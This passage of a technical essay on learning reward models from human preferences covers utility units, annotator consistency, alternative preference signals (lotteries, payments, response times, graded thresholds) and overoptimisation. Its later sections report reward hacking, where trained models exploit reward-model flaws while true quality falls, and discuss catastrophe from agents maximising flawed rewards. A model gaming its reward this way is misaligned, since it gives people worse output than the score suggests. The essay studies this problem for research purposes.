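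The paper recommends normalising over every option the decision-maker might face, weighting each by its probability before any evidence comes in. This avoids the cycles and allows some decisions to matter more to one person than to another. Option d would also cause no trouble if the list had included it from the start. But nobody can write out such a list. The paper acknowledges that its recommendation would be hard to use, but defends it as an account of what the right decision is, not as a method for reaching it.

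To compare units of utility, developers in practice normalise over some sample of answers. The unit therefore changes with what the language model writes, as it does in GRPO.

### Pooling annotators who are not equally consistent

Developers who train one reward model on labels from many people are combining those people's preferences, though they seldom choose a rule for doing so. The standard Bradley–Terry loss in effect gives more weight to people who choose more consistently.

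Suppose Ann and Ben compare answers A and B equally often. A is 1 true point better for Ann, and B is 1 true point better for Ben, so the answers tie in total if their points are comparable. Ann's choice consistency β is 2 and Ben's is 0.5, so Ann chooses A 88% of the time and Ben chooses it 38% of the time. A single reward fitted to all the labels matches the average rate of 63%, which puts A ahead by 0.53 points. For the fitted reward to be a tie, Ben would have to care four times as much as Ann, with B 4 points better for him.

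The pooled reward would not be a fair total even if both people chose equally consistently. If β is 1 for both, A is 3 points better for Ann and B is 30 points better for Ben, then Ann chooses A 95% of the time and Ben almost always chooses B. The fitted reward puts B ahead by only 0.09 points, although B's total advantage is 27. Ben already chooses B almost every time, so a stronger preference would have almost no effect on the fitted reward.

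A developer could estimate each person's consistency and correct for it. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train a shared reward function together with a number α for each annotator, where

log-odds of A over B = α × (r(A) − r(B))

This α plays the part of β, except that it can be zero for someone who answers at random, or negative for someone who systematically gives the wrong answer. Hosseini and colleagues prove that unlimited labels identify the shared reward and every α, up to one multiplier and one offset for the whole system, if two conditions hold:

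- The comparisons connect all the items, counting only annotators whose α is not zero.
- Shared comparisons connect all of those annotators. Two annotators share a comparison if both labelled the same pair and its two items have different rewards.

The second condition makes people's consistency comparable. If Ann's log-odds on a shared pair are 2 and Ben's are 0.5, and the reward gap is the same for both, then Ann's α must be four times Ben's. A chain of shared pairs extends the comparison to people who never labelled the same pair.

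The theorem assumes that everyone has the same reward function, so it cannot be used to compare how much different people care. It also does not resolve the ambiguity that Hess and Train found between scale and taste.

The assumption of a shared reward is more harmful when people disagree. If Ann's log-odds are 2 in favour of A and Ben's are 0.5 in favour of B, the model can fit both perfectly with a shared gap of 2, an α of 1 for Ann and an α of −0.25 for Ben. Ben's choices of B then count as evidence that A is better. This is useful if Ben is a saboteur, which is the case the method is meant for, but he could make the same choices because he sincerely prefers B.

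The multiplier in the theorem can also be negative, which reverses the whole reward function. Hosseini and colleagues depend on a majority of annotators being reliable to get the sign right. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who gave reversed answers, the learned rewards had the right sign after training in all 200 runs when they started at zero, but in only 36% of runs when they started at large random values. With one reliable annotator and three who gave reversed answers, training from zero never produced the right sign.

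In these simulations each annotator labelled separate pairs, so the second condition did not hold. Hosseini and colleagues explain that training a single reward function on everyone's labels still links the annotators, but they do not claim that this identifies anything. The simulated learner also had the advantage of a reward function with the same mathematical form as the true one. Developers who train on real preferences don't know that form.

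Having some annotators label the same pairs would meet the second condition, but it requires paying for repeated labels. Without any overlap, differences between people can be mistaken for differences between tasks. If Ann labels only emails and Ben labels only contracts, a lower β on contracts could mean that contracts are harder to judge or that Ben is less consistent than Ann, and we can't tell which from their labels.

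## What evidence beyond choices could fix the scale?

Ann's and Ben's labels record only which answer each preferred, and more labels of the same kind would leave the same explanations possible. Developers can also offer people lotteries, ask what an improvement is worth in money, measure how long people take to choose, or have them grade one answer at a time. Each method replaces the assumption of constant noise with the assumption that something else stays constant.

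### Lotteries

Economists call the earlier question about Bangkok, Cardiff and Amsterdam a standard gamble, and developers could ask raters the same kind of question about answers. If a rater who maximises expected reward is indifferent between answer B for certain and a lottery with a 25% chance of answer A and a 75% chance of answer C, the reward gap between B and C is a quarter of the gap between A and C. This calculation doesn't use a noise distribution, so it doesn't matter how often raters change their minds, as long as developers can find the point of indifference.

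Lotteries can also link emails with contracts, as they linked cookery with tax. The true reward gap between a good and a poor result was 1 for emails and 8 for contracts, but both learned gaps were 2. Suppose an assistant will handle one email and one contract, and the two rewards add up. Under the true rewards, a rater would accept up to a 12.5% risk of spoiling the contract to turn a poor email into a good one, but under the learned rewards the rater would accept any risk below 100%.

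This method is weak because people don't treat probabilities as the theory requires, as the Allais problem showed. If a rater treats a 25% chance as if it were 30%, the true B–C gap is 30% of the A–C gap, and the developer's figure is a sixth too low. The error can be much larger for rare harms. A rater who is indifferent between a certain spelling slip and a 0.1% risk of a dangerous dose seems to think the dose is 1,000 times as bad as the slip. If that rater treats 0.1% as if it were 1%, the dose is only 100 times as bad in their view.

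Distorted probabilities do less damage when every question uses the same ones. Let w be the weight a rater really gives to a 25% chance, with 1 − w for the other 75%, and let E be a slightly better answer than D. The developer starts from an answer X₀ and looks for an X₁ such that "X₁ with a 25% chance, otherwise D" is as good as "X₀ with a 25% chance, otherwise E". The next step is to find an X₂ that stands in the same relation to X₁. Then

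w(r(X₁) − r(X₀)) = (1 − w)(r(E) − r(D)) = w(r(X₂) − r(X₁))

The steps from X₀ to X₁ and from X₁ to X₂ are equal whatever w is. This works well for things that can be varied in small amounts, such as sums of money. It is much harder with written answers, because the developer would have to write an X₁ of exactly the right quality.

Some raters may have no point of indifference. For example, a person might refuse to accept any risk of a dangerous dose, however small, in exchange for correct spelling. That preference violates the continuity axiom, and no finite ratio describes it.

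### Why order alone is not enough

People already use money to value very different things. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) propose asking labellers how much they would pay for a better response. To show why developers need this kind of information, they first prove that no algorithm that sees only which of two responses is better can pick the most preferred language model for every set of feasible models and every possible preference. This holds however many labels the algorithm gets.

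The proof uses two models that give different responses to only two prompts:

1. The first model gives the better response to prompt 1, and the second model gives the better response to prompt 2.
2. One developer cares more about prompt 1 and prefers the first model. Another cares more about prompt 2 and prefers the second model. They agree about which response to each prompt is better.
3. Both developers would supply exactly the same labels, so the algorithm picks the same model for both.
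4. Whichever model it picks, one developer prefers the other.

The theorem assumes that labels are free of noise. Someone who trusts the Bradley–Terry model could reply that choice rates contain information about the size of gaps. Whitfill and Slocum respond with the example of the spelling slip and the dangerous dose, and add that most data sets have only one label per pair, so there is no rate to observe. Because their theorem only rules out learning the trade-off from order alone, the case against learning it from noise depends on these separate arguments.

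They also prove that knowing someone's preferences over whole models lets a developer determine the reward up to one positive multiplier for all prompts and a separate offset for each prompt. The proof treats prompts as states of the world and allows utilities to depend on the state.

### What people would pay

Whitfill and Slocum showed labellers two responses and asked for the most they would happily spend to get the better one. A reward model can then learn from these amounts by minimising

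(r(better response) − r(worse response) − amount)²

If the amounts equal the true gaps, they identify every gap in dollars and make gaps on different prompts comparable, but they leave each prompt's offset undetermined. The paper also gives a version of DPO, called CDPO, that fits the amounts directly.

Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave over 25,000 judgments on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic data set. Some judgments used money, and others used a scale on which a reference improvement was worth 1. The labellers reported that naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing alone.

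To check whether the amounts contain real information, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices. On held-out pairs, the mean squared error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower for the model trained on amounts. The error could be much lower even if the amounts were pure noise, although Whitfill and Slocum argue that the two errors would then be similar. Suppose labellers named $0.50 or $1.50 at random, and the model trained on choices produced gaps of 0.5 or 1.5 that were unrelated to the amounts. Its mean squared error would be 0.5. A model trained on the amounts would learn to predict $1 every time, so its error would be 0.25, which is 50% lower, even though neither model had learned anything about the strength of preferences.

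They also report that the amounts are more peaked than a logistic distribution, and take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. But that model describes the noise in a single choice and doesn't specify how gaps are distributed across pairs.

A more direct test compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the rates were 91.7% and 33.3%. These add up to more than 100% because ties counted as correct for both methods. This is the best evidence that the amounts help with trade-offs between prompts. The researchers had tried several designs in a pilot and expanded the promising one, so the true advantage may be smaller.

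In a simulation, another reward model supplied exact gaps, and CDPO reached about 50% higher reward than DPO. This shows that the algorithm can use accurate gaps, but it doesn't test whether people can supply them. With the real amounts and a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the results were as follows:

| Measure | DPO (choices) | CDPO (amounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
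| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As one would hope, the results were better where more is at stake and worse on style. But both models ranked held-out pairs only slightly better than chance, and CDPO's advantage depended on the KL penalty. With a tenth of the original penalty weight, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. With two and a half times the original weight, both ranked 34% correctly. The two models' scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU differed by less than half a point.

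### Is a stated dollar a constant unit?

The method assumes that utility is linear in money, so that $5 is worth five times as much as $1. This is reasonable for small sums but fails when an improvement is worth a large part of what someone has to spend. For example, suppose a labeller has $100 and logarithmic utility of money, and the true values of three improvements are in the ratio 1 to 100 to 500. If the labeller would pay about $1 for the smallest improvement, they would pay about $63 for the next and $99 for the largest. The dollar amounts compress the biggest gaps, as choice rates do, though much less severely.

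Stated amounts must also be sincere. Labellers in the experiment did not actually pay the amounts they stated, and they were pricing answers to other people's questions. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier work in which real and hypothetical payments were not very different. Exaggerating every amount by the same factor would do no harm, because it would only change the unit. Exaggeration that varies by topic would distort the scale, for instance if labellers named large sums for medical advice because that seemed responsible. The labellers also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which rewarded guessing the usual answer. Finally, people won't pay to remove an error they haven't noticed, so this method can also miss a gap when labellers pay little attention.

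The third assumption is that the developer can safely divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. Whitfill and Slocum justify this by their theorem that multiplying the reward by a constant changes nothing. But the theorem applies only if the constant is the same for the whole reward function, and this step uses a different one for each labeller. Suppose Ann values two medical improvements at $10 and $30, and Ben values two stylistic ones at $1 and $3. Dividing by the standard deviations turns both pairs into 1 and 3. The medical improvements then count no more than the stylistic ones, which is the mistake the method is meant to prevent.

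If every labeller gets a random sample of the same prompts, differences in spread mostly reflect the labellers, and dividing by the spread gives them equal weight, as variance normalisation does. That may be sensible here, because the paper uses labellers to measure one developer's preferences. But only one labeller judged each training item, so the training data can't be used to compare labellers directly on the same item. On a small separate set, the labellers' agreement was about 67%, which is low if it means picking the same response, since guessing would give 50%.

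### Timing the choices

People tend to choose faster when they have a clear preference. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses this pattern to infer preferences without assuming a shape for the noise, which isn't possible with choice rates alone.

Choice rates can rank two options in the wrong order. Suppose that, at the moment of choice, reward plus noise favours A by 1 point in 60% of cases and B by 5 points in the other 40%. If the noise averages zero, the true gap is 1.4 points in favour of B, but the Bradley–Terry model would rank A higher because most choices go to A. The mistake would show up in response times, because the choices of B would be much faster.

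The economists' condition compares how often people choose each option within a given response time. If they choose A more often than B within every time limit, A has the higher reward. The argument assumes that larger momentary differences between the options produce faster choices, but it doesn't require a formula for how much faster. Choices made within a time limit are then those where the momentary difference exceeded some minimum size, so differences above any given size favour A more often than B. The average difference must therefore favour A, and if the noise has zero mean, that average is the true difference in reward.

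This condition establishes which answer is better but gives little information about how much better. If Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also assume that the noise has the same distribution for every pair, they can predict choice rates for pairs that nobody has compared. That assumption is a version of constant β, and whether β is the same for emails and contracts is in doubt.

Drift-diffusion models describe the decision itself. Evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better answer at a speed equal to the true gap Δ, with random fluctuations on the way. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a or −a. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas when the fluctuations have a variance of 1 per unit of time:

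log-odds of A over B = 2aΔ

average time = a × tanh(aΔ) / Δ

β is therefore 2a, so people who wait for more evidence choose more consistently. The rate of choosing A minus the rate of choosing B equals tanh(aΔ), and dividing it by the average time gives Δ/a. Choices reveal a multiplied by Δ, and times reveal Δ divided by a, so together they determine both numbers.

Response times would settle the email and contract example if the fluctuations were the same size for both. But suppose the gap, the barrier and the standard deviation of the fluctuations all equal 1 for emails and 8 for contracts. In both cases, people then choose the good answer 88% of the time and take 0.76 units of time on average. These numbers also give contracts a β of 0.25, as in the original example. Response times can be used to separate a difference in caution from a difference in stakes, but not to detect a change of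 unit that also rescales the fluctuations.

When the fluctuations are constant, response times are most useful for nearly unanimous choices. With a equal to 1, gaps of 3 and 6 give choice rates of 99.75% and 99.9994%, which would be hard to distinguish in most data sets, but the average response times are 0.33 and 0.17. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of their estimator grows only polynomially with the size of the rewards, while that of the usual estimator grows exponentially. Their experiments on synthetic data and preferences between images support this.

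Response times are harder to use for text, because the recorded time includes reading. Sawarni and colleagues designed their training loss so that small errors in the assumed reading time have little effect, but the errors may be large, since a contract can take fifty times as long to read as an email. Stevens's objection would still apply even if decision times were measured perfectly, because a rater may spot a spelling mistake faster than a dangerous dose, even though the dose matters more.

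*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies the same model to distribution shift across people. It proves that a system given only a new group's choices cannot always adapt to that group's reward function, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. The result again assumes fixed barriers and fluctuations.

### Using only the order of strengths

ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, makes weaker assumptions about response times. It ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to faster choices. It doesn't compare times across annotators, who may read at different speeds, and it assumes only that stronger preferences produce faster choices. In principle, a complete ranking of gaps can identify utility up to its unit and offset if the options are varied enough. For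 example, if the utility gap from A to B equals the gap from B to C, then B lies halfway between A and C.

In simulations with known rewards, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% as much data. The researchers measured how well learned reward gaps correlated with true ones, so the test covers the gaps' relative sizes but not their overall unit.

Real response times were not a useful signal of preference strength on MultiPref, a data set with 227 annotators, perhaps because annotators also had to write justifications while being timed. Annotators' own statements that a preference was "clear" or "slight" raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Agreement among the four annotators of each pair raised it by 3.0 points. But agreement is itself a choice rate, so the most successful signal in the experiment still relies on the old assumption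 that people disagree less when more is at stake.

### Grading single answers

Grading a single answer as "acceptable" or "excellent" gives information that no comparison can, because the grade applies to that answer alone. Fang and colleagues prove that two such grade thresholds are enough to identify both an answer's average reward and the amount of noise around it.

Put the thresholds at τ₁ and τ₂, and suppose raters' impressions of an answer follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. The share of raters who place the answer above each threshold shows how many standard deviations the mean lies above it. Call these numbers z₁ and z₂. Then

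s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "excellent" is 1. If 84% of raters find an answer acceptable and 50% find it excellent, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the average rating r and the spread s are both 1. If 69% find another answer acceptable and 50% find it excellent, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is still 0, so r is still 1 but s is 2. Raters think equally well of both answers on average but disagree more about the second. The distance between the thresholds sets the unit, and their position fixes the offset of every prompt.

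The tests of this method provide less evidence about human thresholds than the theorem might suggest, because Fang and colleagues placed the thresholds at fixed quantiles of scores from a separate reward model or a language model acting as judge. When they trained on MultiPref with anchors from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy was 80.4% on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 71.7% for the Bradley–Terry model, but slightly lower on the PPE-P benchmark, at 58.2% compared with 59.3%. Half the anchor labels worked nearly as well as all of them. Some of the gain may come simply from training on a stronger model's scores. If the scores come from a reward model trained only on pairs, its offsets are no better founded than the ones it is supposed to correct.

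Human raters probably don't use "acceptable" to mean the same level of quality in every domain. A rater may call a haiku acceptable by the standards of haikus and a contract review acceptable by the standards of lawyers. If the step from acceptable to excellent is worth 1 true point for emails and 8 for contracts, and the developer sets both to 1, the formula will make the contract rewards eight times too small. Khorasani and colleagues note the same weakness in models of graded preferences, where boundaries that move with the prompt can offset any change of scale. Training on average ratings helped in the Poolwise selection test, but that test also measured quality by ratings, so it could not detect a shift in standards that all annotators shared.

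Fixed examples would make better thresholds than words. A developer could show raters one particular email answer and ask whether a contract review is worth more to them. This works only if raters can sensibly compare answers to different prompts, and developers chose to compare answers to the same prompt because people find such comparisons difficult.

### Known margins

A label that says how much better one response is can also separate the gap from the noise, provided the developer knows its size in units of reward. Khorasani and colleagues work out exactly when this is possible. For each comparison in their model, the log-odds that one response beats another by at least a margin m are

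score = (Δ − m) / q

where Δ is the reward gap and q is a noise scale shared by all comparisons for the prompt. Suppose the score for one pair is 1.5 with a margin of 1 and 1.0 with a margin of 2. Subtracting the equations gives 1/q = 0.5, so q is 2 and Δ is 4.

Their theorem covers any set of comparisons for one prompt. The scores determine q and all the compared gaps if and only if no set of fixed numbers, one for each response, reproduces every margin as a difference. If such numbers exist, they can be combined with the rewards, and q adjusted to match, without changing any score. A single comparison of two responses therefore never identifies the scale. With three responses, margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C don't identify it either, because the numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduce all three. If the margins are instead 1, 1 and 1, no such numbers exist, and the scale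 is identified.

Real data almost never meet the condition. Khorasani and colleagues found that it held for none of the 6,765 prompts in their HelpSteer2 training data and for 12 of 22,756 in HelpSteer3. Even those 12 prompts don't fix the scale, because the theorem assumes the scores are known, and a data set contains only labels.

The margins aren't really known either. The labels grade a preference from 1 to 3, and the method assumes by default that these grades are equally spaced. The grades carry some information. When the other annotators of a HelpSteer3 pair all leaned weakly in one direction, the remaining annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time, and when they leaned more strongly, the remaining annotator always agreed. But the higher agreement could reflect a larger gap or less noise, and the researchers say their audit can't distinguish the two.

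The learned noise scale also helped training on a second test, the AlpacaEval benchmark. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-Turbo was 21.6%, compared with 17.8% when the scale was the same for every prompt and 16.4% for DPO.

A developer could create a known margin with real money by asking people to choose between two answers to their own question and paying them to take the worse one. In an invented version of the email and contract example, 88% of people choose the good answer to either request when there is no payment. A payment of $0.50 splits choices evenly for the email, and $4 does so for the contract. The gaps are then $0.50 and $4, a ratio of eight, and β per dollar is 4 for the email and 0.5 for the contract. As with the slow and fast trains, the even split gives the gap without an assumed shape for the noise. This design seems the most promising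 for ordinary requests because it uses real choices instead of stated amounts and measures the noise in each domain separately. It would be expensive, and it would provide little information about harms that people can't see or that no payment would make them accept.

| Evidence | What it identifies | How well it has worked | What must stay constant between training and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | Ratios of gaps, across topics if the lotteries mix topics | People distort probabilities, most seriously for rare harms; Whitfill and Slocum leave lottery ratings for language models to future work | How people weigh each probability |
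| Willingness to pay | Gaps in dollars, comparable across prompts but without offsets | Better choices between whole models in a small test; mixed results in full training | The value of a dollar, and any exaggeration in stated amounts |
| Response times | The better option; with a drift-diffusion model, also the gap relative to the fluctuations | Good in simulations and with images, poor on MultiPref's text | The link between time and strength, reading time, and the size of the fluctuations |
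| Grades against two thresholds | Gaps, offsets and noise, in units of the distance between thresholds | Mostly higher benchmark accuracy, with thresholds taken from other models | What "acceptable" and "excellent" mean in each domain |
| Known margins | Gaps and noise scale for a prompt, if no fixed numbers reproduce the margins | Better trained models, but almost no prompts meet the condition | The size of each margin in units of reward |

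## What goes wrong when a system optimises an extrapolated reward?

Most developers have only comparisons, yet they use the learned reward on new requests. The true gap between a good and a poor answer was 1 point for emails and 8 points for contracts, but the model fitted both as 2. Suppose an assistant can take an action that is certain to turn a poor email into a good one but has a 20% chance of turning a good contract review into a poor one. The action's true value is 1 − 0.2 × 8 = −0.6, but its fitted value is 2 − 0.2 × 2 = +1.6. An assistant that maximises the fitted reward therefore takes the action, even though that reward ranks the answers to each request correctly.

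### Order, unit and shape

A learned reward can go wrong outside its training data in three ways:

- Wrong order: a worse answer gets a higher reward than a better one.
- Wrong unit: the order is right and gaps within a region are in proportion, but a point is worth more or less there than elsewhere.
- Wrong shape at the extremes: the order is right and ordinary answers are correctly spaced, but gaps involving the best or worst answers are too large or too small.

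| Error | Picking the best answer to one prompt | Training with a KL penalty | Taking risks or trading one region against another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | Can pick a worse answer | Can make worse answers more common | Can reverse the choice |
| Wrong unit | No effect | Acts as the wrong penalty weight | Can reverse the choice between regions |
| Wrong shape | No effect | Moves the model too far or too little at the extremes | Can reverse choices that involve extreme outcomes |

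In an invented example of wrong shape, three contract reviews have true rewards of 0, 2 and 2.1, and the model gives them 0, 2 and 5. A developer who picks the top-scoring review still gets the best one. But an even chance of getting the best or the worst review has a learned value of 2.5, which is higher than the value of getting the middle review for certain, although the true value of that gamble is only 1.05. Training with a KL penalty of weight 1 multiplies the odds of the best review against the middle one by about 20, whereas the true rewards would multiply them by about 1.1.

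### How optimisation changes the distribution

Optimisation favours answers whose learned reward is too high. As Zhao points out, the optimised model may use styles, lengths and loopholes that were rare in the raters' data. Under the KL-penalised optimum, overestimating an answer's reward by 3 points multiplies its odds by an extra e^(3/λ), or about 400 when λ is 0.5. If all answers are equally good, an answer with that error goes from one in 10,000 to about 4% of the output.

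Some loss of this kind is unavoidable but mild. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a learned reward that equals the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, an answer with learned reward s has an expected true reward of

s × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

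Under these assumptions, answers with higher scores are always better on average, but by less than the difference in scores. In their experiments, the true reward eventually fell as the learned reward rose, so they conclude that the assumptions fail or that another effect is also involved.

The assumptions can fail, for example, when the noise is larger on unfamiliar answers. Suppose 99% of a model's answers are familiar and 1% are unfamiliar. True rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, but the noise variance is 0.25 on familiar answers and 4 on unfamiliar ones.

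| Learned reward | Share of unfamiliar answers at that score | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1% | 1.19 |
| 3 | 7% | 2.27 |
| 4.5 | 69% | 1.75 |
| 6 | Over 99% | 1.21 |

Selecting for a higher score improves the answers up to a score of about 3.5. Above that, most of the selected answers are unfamiliar, and an answer that scores 6 is about as good as one that scores 1.5. The prompts and the reward model are the same throughout.

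### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, called this decline overoptimisation and measured it. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters played the part of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b for fitted constants, they found

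gold reward gained by best-of-n = d(a − b × d)

gold reward gained by reinforcement learning = d(a − b × log d)

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. By the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

The gold model always chose the response with the higher gold reward, so its labels contained no disagreement that could set a unit of reward. Gao and colleagues set the units afterwards by shifting every reward model to average zero on the starting model's answers, giving the gold rewards a variance of 1, and rescaling each smaller model to fit a set of graded gold preferences. This made the gold and smaller models' scales roughly comparable on ordinary answers, so the gap that opened between them under optimisation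 reflects errors on the kinds of answers that optimisation reached.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no better than stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for DPO and related methods. Smaller models relied more on length when they extrapolated, but correcting for length did not prevent the overoptimisation.

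### How much optimisation can the data support?

The 2022 curves gave no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

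σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once the data are the limit, gains come very slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from 1,000 to a trillion. A KL budget much larger than log(pM) buys nothing and risks overoptimisation.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, and a curve in log M explained 99.0%. The difference in fit was slightly greater for the larger reward models. The experiment is good evidence that peak gold reward rises slowly with more data, but weaker evidence that it follows √log M rather than log M.

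Noisier choices lower the gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee, but not its rate of growth. Their theory assumes that all answers share one σ, so it does not cover a changed unit and cannot represent contracts on which everything matters eight times as much. It also assumes that the learned reward is the best possible estimate from the data. Optimising such a reward further stops helping but never does harm, so the declines in practice must come from networks whose estimates are worse.

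Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about very capable agents. A robot controlled by a random network will probably fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function will do everything it can to bring about the highest-scoring outcome, which may look nothing like the present world. They call a result catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the performance of these two robots, and they give conditions under which an agent that fully optimises a learned reward for outcomes falls below that threshold.

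Under those conditions, avoiding catastrophe would take an impractical amount of information about the true reward, and one choice between two responses provides at most one bit. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results. How far this applies to real systems depends on whether the conditions hold, especially the assumption that almost all outcomes are nearly worthless compared with the present one. The argument doesn't depend on the reward's unit, because multiplying the learned reward by a positive constant doesn't change which outcome ranks highest.

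### Training a new agent from a finished reward

Developers often alternate between training an agent and collecting comparisons of its behaviour, so they can correct some of the reward's errors as the agent finds them. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the final reward from this process and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The environment's rules stayed the same, so a learned reward can fail even when actions have the same effects as before.

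One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. When the original agent trained for longer between rounds of comparisons, it ran better, but new agents trained on its finished reward ran worse. The number of comparisons was the same in each case. McKinney and colleagues suggest that, with longer training, the data contained mostly good running and few examples of the transition from bad to good. A new agent starts out running badly, and the reward gives it little useful guidance at that stage.

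In another task, an agent earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original agents seldom entered the outer room, so the data barely constrained the rewards there, and some networks assigned places in it higher rewards than any in the inner room. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Although these were small simulations with artificial preferences, they show that an agent's good behaviour is poor evidence that the reward it learned from is correct, since that reward may be accurate only where the agent has been.

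### Testing the size of gaps on unfamiliar data

Most tests of reward models on new data check only the order of responses. *RMGAP* (2026), for example, evaluates 24 model configurations on diverse preferences. It measures whether a model picks the better of two responses, whether it ranks the best response above all the others, and whether its ranking stays the same when the prompt is paraphrased. Multiplying all the rewards for one topic by eight would change none of these results.

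Even the order of a reward model's scores can be unreliable, and when it is, a developer has to worry about that before worrying about their units. In *DualEval* (2026), a public reward model agreed with people on 57% of 195 coding comparisons and 71% of 120 mathematics comparisons, while a proprietary one agreed on 74% and 88%.

Calibration tests come closer to measuring the size of rewards. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an average gap between predicted and actual results of 26.7 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter baseline, compared with 5.2 points for the best model trained with its method. Accuracy rose from 70% to 91%. But the test sorts responses into bad, normal and good, so it can't detect errors in the size of rewards within a tier. A dangerous answer and a useless one might both count as bad.

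Process reward models give clearer evidence. They score unfinished solutions, often to mathematics problems, by the chance that a language model will reach the right answer from there. This score has a natural unit because researchers can have the language model finish the solution many times and count the successes. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that the scores were consistently too high, especially for weaker language models. Fine-tuning brought the average error close to zero, but other calibration methods did poorly on AIME competition problems outside the data they were fitted to. A score of 0.8 can therefore correspond to a different chance of success when the language model or the kind of problem changes.

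A reward can also be calibrated at the start of training and lose its calibration later. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the win rate implied by a reward model with the win rate according to a separate language model. The two matched well until the trained model began to exploit flaws in the reward (reward hacking). After that, with the raw reward, the learned score kept rising while the win rate fell.

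No test of choice probabilities would catch the error on emails and contracts, because the predicted choice rates are correct.

### Bounded and concave transformations

Developers can transform a learned reward before optimising it, but no formula based only on the fitted scores will correct the unit. If answers for emails and contracts have the same fitted scores, a formula that treats both alike keeps the two gaps equal, at some positive size g. The action with the 20% risk then has a value of g − 0.2g, which is positive for any such g. A transformation can still limit the damage when the reward has the wrong shape at high scores.

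Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one as follows:

1. Call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is P(good) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref)), where r_ref is the reference's reward.
2. Aim for a model that gives each response a probability proportional to p₀ × P(good)^(1/λ), where p₀ is its probability under the original model.
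3. Training on a reward u with a KL penalty leads to probabilities proportional to p₀ × e^(u/λ).
4. These match when u is the logarithm of P(good), which is called the log-sigmoid of r − r_ref.

The transformed reward rises almost one point for each point of r far below the reference, and levels off towards zero above it. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With λ = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01.

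Subtracting the reference's reward also removes each prompt's arbitrary offset, which would otherwise determine where on the curve a response falls. The researchers used a polite refusal as the reference for harmlessness and the 85th percentile of sampled responses' rewards for helpfulness. They trained models at several penalty weights, and the transformed reward gave larger improvements than the raw one for the same KL divergence. However, the method requires extra samples to estimate the reference and reduces the incentive to improve answers that already beat it.

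Fu and colleagues used the probability P(good) itself as the reward, so the reward stays between 0 and 1. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with each method and measured each trained model's length-corrected win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
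| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| P(good) | 70.8% |

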